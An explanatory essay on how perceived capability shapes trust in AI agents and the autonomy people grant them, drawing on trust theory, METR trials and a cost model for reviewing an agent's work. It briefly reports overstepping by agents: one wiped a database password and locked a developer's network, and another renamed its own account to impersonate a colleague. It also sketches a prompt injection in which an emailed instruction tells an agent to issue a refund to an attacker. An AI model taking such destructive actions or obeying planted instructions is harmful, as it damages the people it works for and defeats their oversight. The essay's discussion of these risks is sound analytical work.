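# How Perceived Capability Affects Trust in AI and Willingness to Grant It Autonomy

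## Capability, trust, reliance and autonomy: what the words mean

Perceived capability is what a person believes an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, which may differ from what it can actually do. Psychologists, engineers and survey researchers study how that belief affects whether the person trusts the system and how much they let it do without asking. Pilots and factory operators had to decide how much work to leave to machines long before there were chatbots. The subject matters more with AI agents, which take actions, such as editing files or making purchases, as well as answering questions. A person can think an agent is highly skilled and still refuse to let it act alone. Distinguishing between capability, trust, reliance and autonomy resolves much of the apparent contradiction.

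Ian Sharland is a software developer who lets an AI agent write a large share of the code he ships. In *Why I let an AI write code but never merge it* (2026), he writes that most days the agent is "genuinely better than me at the boring end of a task". He has never let it merge its own work, which would mean adding it to the main body of code from which developers build the product, and he doesn't plan to. He checks each assumption in the agent's specifications before it writes any code, and every merge requires his approval and a set of passing automated tests.

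Perceived capability is a person's opinion of a system's skill, and Sharland's opinion of the agent's skill is high. Reliance is using or accepting a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. Sharland relies on the agent when he uses the code it writes. Delegation is handing a task to a system, with or without reviewing the result, and he delegates a lot to the agent. Autonomy is how far a system may act without a person approving each step. Sharland gives the agent some autonomy while it drafts and tests code, but none when the code is merged.

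Some papers use "delegation" more narrowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) use the word only when the person hands over the decision itself, and call it "consultation" when the person takes suggestions but still decides. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), a study of experienced programmers, likewise describes their work with agents as collaboration, not delegation. In the narrow sense, Sharland only consults. That seems an odd description of someone who has handed over most of his typing, so the broad sense is more useful, with autonomy treated separately.

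People can rely on a system they trust very little. One programmer surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) in *From Delegation to Action Approval* complained that the AI made more work than it saved, and added that "we are very pressured to use it". Trust can also exist without reliance, since an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

### What trust rests on

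Most research on trust in AI borrows its definition from a theory about trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control it. Applied to AI, trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions because they expect those actions to go well. This willingness is essential to trust, so being able to predict what someone will do is not enough. Employees may know that their boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, but that doesn't make them trust him.

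Being willing to take a risk is also different from taking it. According to Mayer and colleagues, a person weighs trust against the risk they see in the situation and goes ahead only if the trust is greater. In their account, monitoring is a sign that the person has not taken the risk. So Sharland, who reads the code before he merges it, is declining a risk. We can't tell from this how much he trusts the agent, because trust that is enough for a throwaway script may not be enough for a payment system. The programmer Steve Yegge, quoted in Willison (2025), calls coding agents "extremely powerful tools". He had given one access to his live systems, where it wiped a database password and locked his network, but he had not yet given any of them access to his bank account.

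Mayer and colleagues grouped the reasons for trusting someone into three categories. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain, so a company may trust a good analyst with the figures but not with a call to its most important customer. *Benevolence* is the other party's wish to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit in it. *Integrity* means that the other party keeps to principles the trusting person finds acceptable. Trust depends on how the trusting person perceives these qualities.

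Each of these can vary independently of the others. A junior employee may hesitate to confess a mistake to a potential mentor, a senior manager of great ability and known integrity, because the manager has no particular attachment to the employee and might use the information for the company's good. The employee may also hesitate to confide in a well-meaning but unskilled mentor, who could damage the employee's career by telling the wrong people. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, before they know anything about the other party.

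It is not obvious what benevolence would mean for an autopilot. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, adapted the scheme to machines. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record so far. *Process* is how it works, including whether its methods suit the situation and whether the operator can understand them. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. The grounds in the two schemes correspond, and the right-hand column of the table below gives an example of each for a coding agent.

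| Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | For a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Does the code work, and does it work every time? |
| Integrity | Process | Does the agent keep to the request and disclose what it left undone? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Whose interests did the company build it to serve? |

Among the entries in the table, a judgment of capability bears only on ability, or performance. A developer may learn that this year's agent solves harder problems than last year's and still not know whether it will leave other files alone or where the company sends the code. Capability is also only part of performance, which includes reliability, because an agent that can do a task may not do it every time.

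These grounds for trust are not fully separate. Lee and See point out that people infer one from another, so a long run of good results may persuade an operator that the method behind them is sound. Much caution is also about ability. Sharland's main complaint is that an agent's code tends to be "locally correct and quietly globally wrong": a function does exactly what he asked but breaks an assumption three files away. This is a doubt about ability, though in a different domain from the one he praises. His other complaint, that the agent gives no sign of uncertainty unless he has built something to force it to, is about process.

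Some philosophers argue that people can rely on AI, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. As Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, trust requires a party capable of good will or commitment, and AI is capable of neither. Mayer and colleagues similarly held that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it, because trust requires another party whom one perceives as acting by choice. AI could still meet this condition if people perceive it as acting by choice. Everett and colleagues cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Those participants may be confused about what AI is, but their attitude can still affect what they let it do.

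### A ladder of autonomy

Autonomy is a matter of permission, so one can describe it without mentioning trust. Suppose the task is to change a setting on the database behind a shop's working website. An agent might have any of four degrees of freedom:

1. It suggests. The agent names the setting and the new value, and the developer makes the change.
2. It acts after approval. The agent prepares the command and waits, and the command runs only if the developer agrees.
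3. It acts and reports. The agent makes the change and then tells the developer, who can reverse it if there is still time.
4. It acts alone. The agent changes the setting when its own checks call for it, and the developer finds out only by looking.

The agent can be equally skilled at all four levels. The levels differ in when a person learns of the change. The large step is from acting after approval to acting and then reporting, because the developer can then only repair a mistake, not prevent it.

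Wu and colleagues describe a finer scale of autonomy, by Feng and colleagues, that defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They included these levels in a draft of their questionnaire, but people who tried it found them hard to interpret, so they replaced them with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

The same person can also give an agent different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Gabe Goodhart, a software architect at IBM, described how he works with coding agents in an interview the company published. For a new project, he agrees on a plan with the agent, lets it work almost freely inside the project's folder, and reviews the result afterwards. When he is fixing a bug, he watches each change as the agent proposes it. In both cases, only he commits the changes, which formally records them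 in the project's history. He calls the tools "huge accelerators", and his opinion of them presumably does not change from one task to the next.

The ladder also leaves out ways of keeping control other than approval. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work jointly, watching it live, and reviewing the result. An agent that acts and reports, but works on a test copy with no customer data, may be under tighter control than one that asks permission from someone who clicks "yes" without reading. One developer in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible" before granting more of it, but a more capable agent would not automatically meet any of those conditions.

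### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's actual reliability. Lee and See graph it with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and points below it represent undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust.

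Overtrust and undertrust both cause problems. When the automatic navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See call this misuse. The opposite failure is disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Trust can also be right on average but wrong for particular tasks. If an agent is excellent at writing tests and poor at security, a programmer who trusts it moderately at everything trusts it too little with tests and too much with security.

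Refusing to give an AI autonomy is not always a sign of undertrust. Suppose a developer correctly believes that an agent gets 99 of every 100 database changes right. She may still insist on reviewing each change if a wrong one would close the shop for a day, but let the same agent edit the help pages unsupervised. Her trust matches the agent's record in both cases, but her decision also depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort checking takes.

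### "Do you trust AI?"

Survey researchers often want a single figure for trust, which is difficult because people use the word to mean different things. Everett and colleagues note that someone who says they trust an AI tool may mean that it performs well, that they could rely on it when unsure, that it is in some way sincere or good, or simply that they use it.

Two people who use the same chatbot could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether they trust AI. The chatbot answers correctly nine times in ten. The company that runs it keeps the conversations, may train later models on them, and earns more when people use the chatbot more. One person thinks of the correct answers and says she trusts AI. The other thinks of the medical questions she typed in last month and says she doesn't. A third person might wonder whether the chatbot steers people towards longer conversations,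 which is a question about motives, and a fourth might think of the company's owners. All four answers are honest, and more facts about the chatbot would not necessarily make these people agree, because each is judging something different.

Trusting a company is different from trusting the system it sells. Lee and See report that employees' trust in a supervisor and their trust in the organisation rest on different things, and something similar probably holds for a chatbot and its maker. "AI" is also as vague a term as "trust", since it covers satellite navigation, chatbots and military drones. Mayer and colleagues thought that the question "Do you trust them?" should also specify "trust them to do what?" Three decades later, Everett and colleagues want the question to be "Trust which AI to do what?"

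Asking more questions does not help if the researcher then adds up the answers. Everett and colleagues observe that one widely used scale contains both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". A middling total could come from someone who thinks the system is reliable but unscrupulous, or from someone who thinks it is honest but inept. These two people would probably grant it autonomy in quite different situations. To find out which, a researcher would have to specify the system, the task and the level of autonomy, for example by asking, "Would you let this agent change the shop's database without asking you first?"

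## How people judge an AI's capability, and how that judgment changes trust

People decide whether to let an agent change a shop's database without asking partly based on how often they think it gets such changes right. They rarely look up its success rate, and instead estimate it from what they have seen or heard, such as a demonstration, a colleague's story or a recent bug. Then they compare that estimate, often without noticing, with how well they think they would do the job themselves, and decide whether to hand it over. They can make mistakes at any of these steps. Even if they judge the agent correctly, they may keep the job because they think they would do it better.

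### Estimating reliability

A simple model of the estimate is a count of successes and failures. Suppose a developer's belief about an agent is worth 8 successes and 2 failures. She may have watched it attempt ten tasks, or she may have watched none and have a hunch of about that strength. Either way, she thinks it succeeds 80% of the time. She then gives it five tasks, and it succeeds at 2 and fails at 3. Adding these to what she had gives 10 successes and 5 failures, so her estimate falls to 10 out of 15, or 67%. In general,

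$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{s + a}{s + f + a + b}$$

where *s* and *f* are the successes and failures that her old belief is worth, and *a* and *b* are the new ones. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model. It is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The total number of successes and failures matters as well as their ratio. A colleague whose belief carries the weight of 80 successes and 20 failures also starts at 80%, but the same five tasks lower his estimate only to 78%. Two people can therefore watch an agent make the same mistakes and reasonably reach different opinions of it.

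Under this rule, a success and a failure can also change an estimate by different amounts. From 8 and 2, one more success would raise the developer's estimate to 82%, while one more failure would lower it to 73%. The failure changes her estimate four times as much because she was expecting a success. So a person who thinks highly of a system is not necessarily overreacting if one bad mistake noticeably lowers their opinion of it.

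All this assumes that the tasks are alike, that the agent stays the same, and that she can tell a success from a failure. None of these assumptions is reliable with coding agents. A new version of the model makes some of the old evidence outdated. Code with the hidden faults that Sharland complained about counts as a success until somebody finds them.

### How people depart from the rule

Biswas and colleagues tested how closely people follow Bayes' rule when they use one AI for several purposes. They recruited 240 American adults online and gave each of them ten questions in each of three tasks, which were spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted an AI assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. For each question, the participant either answered or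 let the AI answer. The participant then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

The experimenters also measured how firm each person's starting belief was. Before each task, they asked participants what they would think of the AI if its next answer were correct, and what they would think if it were wrong. If someone expects to change their mind a lot after one answer, their belief carries only as much weight as a few observations. The researchers used these responses to estimate a starting count for each person, like the developer's 8 and 2, and to calculate how far each new answer should move that person's estimate.

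Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies (a slope of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement). At that rate, the developer would end up at about 73% instead of 67%. The benchmark came from participants' own predictions of how they would react, so they changed their minds less than they had expected to. Some of the shortfall may be an artefact, because people place a slider imprecisely and noise in the predicted change pulls this kind of slope towards zero. But the slope stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 under several ways of screening out unusable answers.

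Experience with one task also affected expectations of the next. Someone who finished a task rating the AI 10 points higher than another participant did began the next task rating it 3 to 4 points higher. For example, if one person has just seen the AI do well on pictures and rates it at 85%, and another has just seen it fail at grammar and rates it at 35%, the first would begin a travel planning task rating it about 15 to 20 points higher than the second, even though the AI is equally good at planning for both.

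Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, because they think a fully rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. The participants knew they were dealing with one AI, and it is reasonable to doubt a system's travel planning if it does badly at grammar. They couldn't know how well its skill at one task predicted its skill at another, and the experimenters had set the accuracies so that one was no useful guide to the other. The practical risk remains, since people may credit a fluent chatbot with legal knowledge it doesn't have. The effect may also carry over from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues (2024) in which a poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones.

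People's estimates of the AI's capability differed before they had seen any of its answers. Those who were more inclined to trust automation in general started higher, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point scale. People in this sample who knew more about AI also started slightly higher.

### Comparing the AI with oneself

Whether someone should rely on an AI agent depends on how its accuracy compares with their own. If they estimate that the agent gets 80% of database changes right, a senior programmer who thinks she gets 95% right would do worse by handing them over, while a trainee who thinks he gets 60% right would do better. If the agent improves to 90%, both will think more highly of it, but neither will have a reason to change their decision.

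In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee and Moray (1994) had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could switch between automatic and manual control. The difference between participants' trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, together with each person's leaning towards one mode, explained their choices better than trust or confidence alone. Operators tended to use the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to take over when it didn't.

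The experiment by Biswas and colleagues provides a rough check on this with a modern kind of assistant. They estimated how participants' self-confidence and their belief in the AI's accuracy each affected the choice to let the AI answer, holding the other constant. If a participant is equally likely to delegate or not, a 10-point rise in her belief in the AI raises her chance of delegating from 50% to about 55%. A 10-point rise in her self-confidence instead lowers it to about 46%. If both rise by 10 points, the effects nearly cancel.

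That is roughly the pattern to expect if people subtract their self-confidence from their belief in the AI. Biswas and colleagues describe belief in the AI as the stronger influence, and its coefficient is larger (1.92 against 1.54 for self-confidence), but the gap is small relative to the uncertainty in both estimates. Belief in the AI had the most influence for grammar and the least for picture questions, where most people were already letting the AI answer.

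The subtraction leaves out effort. People often hand over jobs they would do better themselves so they can spend the time on something more valuable. It also leaves out checking. Participants in this experiment could answer or let the AI answer, but they couldn't see the AI's answer first, and a mistake cost them at most part of a bonus of up to £3. Most people who use coding agents can read the work before it takes effect, and records of what they approve show how much they permit in more detail than an all-or-nothing choice does.

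### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

So far, only the accuracy of the advice has mattered. Two well-known sets of experiments suggest that people also care whether it comes from a machine, but the results conflict on whether this raises or lowers their trust.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's future forecasts or to the human's. Those who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had just watched it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attributed this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

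In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants to make estimates, such as the weight of a person in a photograph or a song's place in the charts. Participants then received advice and could revise their estimates. How far they moved towards the advice measured how much weight they gave it. In most of the six experiments, participants moved further when they believed the advice came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

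Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion to algorithms among people who had seen the algorithm make errors, whereas Logg and colleagues gave people advice without showing them how accurate it had been. One reasonable way to reconcile these results is that many people expect a lot of an algorithm and then judge it harshly when it makes a mistake. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which fits what Lee and Moray saw in their plant. The preference was also weaker among experts, as people who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

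The slow updating that Biswas and colleagues measured is compatible with aversion after errors. People can update more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes and still give up on a machine sooner than on a person. Biswas and colleagues could not make the comparison that defines aversion, because their experiment had no human adviser.

Later work has looked at which tasks bring out the aversion. *Feeling or thinking?*, a study of AI customer service in online education, summarises earlier research suggesting that people's willingness to rely on an AI's recommendation varies with how uncertain, subjective and risky the task seems. Filiz and colleagues (2023) varied only the gravity of the decision and found that people rejected the algorithm more often when more was at stake. If the algorithm forecasts more accurately than people do, rejecting it in these cases means losing accuracy where it matters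 most.

Control also matters. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts. These participants were much more willing to use it, even when they could change each forecast only slightly. Such small changes could not have fixed a bad algorithm, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result. A developer who insists on approving an agent's changes may have better reasons than that, but the experiment suggests that people will rely heavily on a system they have seen fail if they keep some control over it.

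### Skill and the capacity to act independently

"Capable" can mean good at solving problems or able to act without instructions. A person might welcome the first in an AI and be uneasy about the second. A paper by Jang separated the two, according to *Building Trust in AI*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI. Jang measured how much people credited AI with *cognitive capacity*, roughly its ability to solve problems, process information and learn, and with *emotional and autonomous capacity*. The figures below show how strongly each was associated with trust after adjusting for the other factors, with higher numbers indicating a stronger link.

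| Perceived capacity | Technical trust | Actor trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 0.280 | 0.106 |
| Emotional and autonomous | 0.147 | 0.278 |

Both kinds of perceived capacity were associated with more trust. Cognitive capacity was the strongest positive predictor of overall trust (0.252) and of trust in the technical side of AI. The other kind of capacity was the stronger predictor of "actor trust", which presumably means trust in the people and companies behind AI, or in AI as an actor. OwnYourAI nevertheless describes cognitive capacity as the strongest predictor both overall and for each component, which doesn't match the result for actor trust. People who saw AI as a risk to society trusted it less on both measures, however capable they thought it was.

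These figures deserve some caution because they come from a company that sells AI advice, not from the paper itself. They are also correlations, and people may credit AI with more ability because they already trust it. Jang's second category is a bigger problem for the question of autonomy because it combines acting independently with having emotions. Someone could easily believe that an AI agent runs a warehouse by itself but feels nothing.

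In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which they described an AI to participants as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Describing the AI as autonomous made it seem more threatening than describing it as sentient did. So the belief that an AI can act by itself may be associated with trust in a survey and still cause alarm in an experiment. Neither the survey nor the experiments show whether people would let the AI act.

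### When experience misleads

Unlike the participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, most people who use AI at work don't see the right answer every time, and they may use it for months without learning how much it helps them. The clearest evidence of this comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR with 16 programmers who maintain large, well-known open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. The 246 tasks averaged two hours each. When allowed to use AI,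 the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's models at the time, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, jobs took 19% longer when they could use AI. The table applies these percentages to a job that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
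| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The experts were less accurate than the programmers, even though they knew the study's design and could earn money for accuracy. But the programmers' error is more surprising, because they had done many jobs both with and without AI and still got the direction of the effect wrong. One likely reason is that nobody does the same job both ways. A programmer who fixes a bug in two hours with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it, and she never finds out whether she guessed right.

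The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 participants. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time per task. The setting was also hard for AI, because the programmers knew their projects intimately and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards. Becker and colleagues used screen recordings and other evidence to examine 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found support for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the other nine.

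Speed is only one part of what people mean by capability. A programmer could be wrong about how much time an AI saves and right about how often its code works, so the trial doesn't prove that these programmers trusted the AI's code too much. It does show that even experts who use a tool regularly can sincerely believe something false about how useful it is.

METR measured the slowdown in early 2025, and its later estimates suggest a speedup. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By February 2026, the data covered more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

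METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said that doing too much "the old fashioned way" was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some programmers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

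METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimates, because the missing people and jobs are the ones for which programmers expected AI to help most. This assumes their expectations were at least roughly right, and the first trial is a reason for caution. But the models had improved a great deal since then, so the new enthusiasm probably had some basis. Either way, the programmers' belief in AI was by then strong enough to make the results of an experiment designed to test it unreliable.

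Other methods give larger estimates but have their own problems. METR (2026) used records of how seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026 to estimate that the work would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without the agent. METR calls this a soft upper limit on the real gain. People give an agent the jobs it is good at, including some they would never have done by hand, so saving 12 hours on a job doesn't necessarily add 12 hours' worth of value.

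When a survey asks people how much AI helps them, their answers may reflect either the time they save or the value they create. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked how much more value they were creating with AI, as distinct from how long the same tasks would have taken without it. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of her data may save a lot of time on something she didn't much need. She could report a huge gain in speed but a small gain in value, and people could base their opinion of the AI's capability on either.

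The most recent attempt, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), assigned every participant the same task instead of letting them choose their own. In this pilot from November, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI, the pilot measured the advantage of one model over the other, not how much faster AI made either group.

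## When a capable system should still be supervised

A developer who thinks an agent gets 99% of its changes right still has to decide whether to check them. That depends on how much a wrong change would cost and how much good a check would do. A simple rule combines four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the result is correct.
- *L* is the loss from an error.
- *d* is the share of errors that review catches.
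- *c* is the verification cost, meaning the time or money needed to check an output before it takes effect.

If the agent acts alone, its errors cost (1 − *p*) × *L* per change on average. If the developer reviews every change, she pays *c* each time, and the errors she misses still cost (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Review is therefore worth its cost when

$$(1 - p) \times d \times L > c$$

Solving for *p* gives the reliability the agent needs before it should act alone:

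$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{d \times L}$$

Suppose reviewing an AI agent's change to an online shop takes $20 of a developer's time and catches 80% of errors. If a mistake on the help pages costs $50, review is worthwhile only when the agent is less than 50% reliable. If a wrong change to the database closes the shop for a day and costs $50,000, review is worthwhile whenever the agent is less than 99.95% reliable. A developer who rates the agent 99% reliable at both jobs should let it edit the help pages unsupervised and review every database change.

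| Loss from an error | Reliability needed to act alone | Saving per review at 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50% | $0.40 |
| $500 | 95% | $4 |
| $5,000 | 99.5% | $40 |
| $50,000 | 99.95% | $400 |

She would struggle to find out whether an agent meets the highest of these thresholds. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 2,000 changes, she would have to see about 6,000 changes in a row without a failure. For a similar reason, METR doesn't report the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this would require many more tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. If the developer revises her opinion as slowly as the participants in Biswas and colleagues' study did, her estimate of *p* will also lag behind the agent's record.

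The threshold also depends on whose loss *L* measures. A wrong database change might cost the shop $50,000, while the developer faces only an awkward meeting that she would pay $500 to avoid. Her threshold is then 95%, so she would let a 99% reliable agent act alone when the shop's owner would not. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this gap formally. In the model, a worker does the task by hand, delegates it without checking, or delegates it and checks the result, whichever is best for her. Two workers who differ only slightly in how well they check can make entirely different choices. A better AI can leave the employer worse off, because some workers respond by delegating more and checking less.

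### Long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time is much less reliable over a job with many steps. If a job has 50 steps, all of them must succeed, and errors are independent, the agent finishes correctly about 60% of the time (0.99 to the 50th power). At 69 steps, its chance of finishing correctly falls below half. Suppose an error costs $100, which puts the threshold for unsupervised work at 75%. The agent could do a one-step job unsupervised, but someone should review the 50-step job.

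Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that compounding also makes small improvements valuable. If an agent's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length of job it can finish half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 693. Someone who judges the agent by single steps might hardly notice the improvement.

The steps in real tasks are not independent, and researchers disagree about how agents' failures accumulate. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour, which would make it 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute.

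Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Two curves that fit the data about equally well gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20, and Ord now calls such figures "deeply uncertain". But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that these curves can't show whether the risk falls during a task. Some tasks are easier than others, and the long ones that agents complete are mostly easy ones, so the failure rate would seem to fall even if it were constant within every task.

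Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available models. A model was less accurate on the same initial steps when asked to do twice as many steps in total. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt. A developer who measures an agent's accuracy on short jobs may therefore overestimate its accuracy on the same steps in long ones.

Agents can sometimes correct themselves, which would raise the 60%. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs, using Anthropic's Claude to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, the agents saw evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it doesn't measure how often agents recover. The typical error occurred about a fifth of the way through a run, so a reviewer who reads the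 plan and the first few steps may prevent more damage than one who reads only the final result.

### What the average loss leaves out

The $50,000 loss assumes that nobody can quickly undo the change. If the developer can restore the old setting within a minute, *L* may be closer to $50, and the agent can safely have much more freedom. But an agent's work is often hard to undo. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. A restored agent may also repeat actions it has already taken, including payments.

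Errors may also come all at once. In the talk abstract *Autonomy theatre*, Vroegop observes that an agent that is right 95% of the time and acts a thousand times a day makes fifty mistakes daily. An agent that made no mistakes for 19 days and a thousand on the twentieth would have the same average. If a business can handle fifty mistakes a day but not a thousand, the second agent needs more supervision, or at least a limit on how many changes it can make before somebody reviews them.

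Supervision can be easier when a system's failures cluster on particular tasks. METR found that among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who learns which tasks fall into each group can focus on checking those that GPT-5 sometimes or always fails.

Rare disasters are easy to leave out of *L*. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $50 each and the other costs $10 million. The average loss is about $10,050, which puts the threshold at 99.75%. A developer who has seen 200 errors has probably seen only $50 ones, so she might think 50% is enough. Even a threshold based on the true average is too low if a $10 million loss would bankrupt the shop, since later successes couldn't make up for it. People pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim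 for much the same reason.

Past reliability is a poor guide when someone is trying to make the system fail. If the agent reads customers' emails, an attacker may send one with instructions to issue a refund to the attacker. Even if the agent resists 99.9% of such attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker will also look for the most expensive error and try to disguise it, so *L* rises and *d* falls. Capping each refund at $50 limits the damage even if the attacker fools the reviewer.

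### How many errors review catches

So far *d* has been 80% regardless of how reliable the agent is, but people tend to check less carefully when a system rarely fails. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little and missing failures as a result. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring this tendency, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found a similar effect in visual search, where people often miss items that rarely appear (cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, 2026).

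Suppose the agent improves to 99.9% on database changes, still below the 99.95% threshold. If review caught 80% of errors, each review would save $40 and be worth its $20 cost. But if the developer has grown so used to correct changes that she catches only 30% of errors, a review saves $15 and is no longer worth doing. Without review, the agent's errors would still cost an average of $50 per change, so the shop needs a check that depends less on her attention, such as trying each change on a copy of the database first.

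Experiments give some idea of how low *d* can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The review reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones, so *d* was 46% and 20% respectively. The researchers made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, which gave these radiologists far more errors to put them on their guard than users of a good system would see.

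Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that passed the available checks. Participants often missed these defects while feeling confident in their judgment. They did better right after the agent had visibly failed, resolving the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases, but they resolved it in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people careful only briefly.

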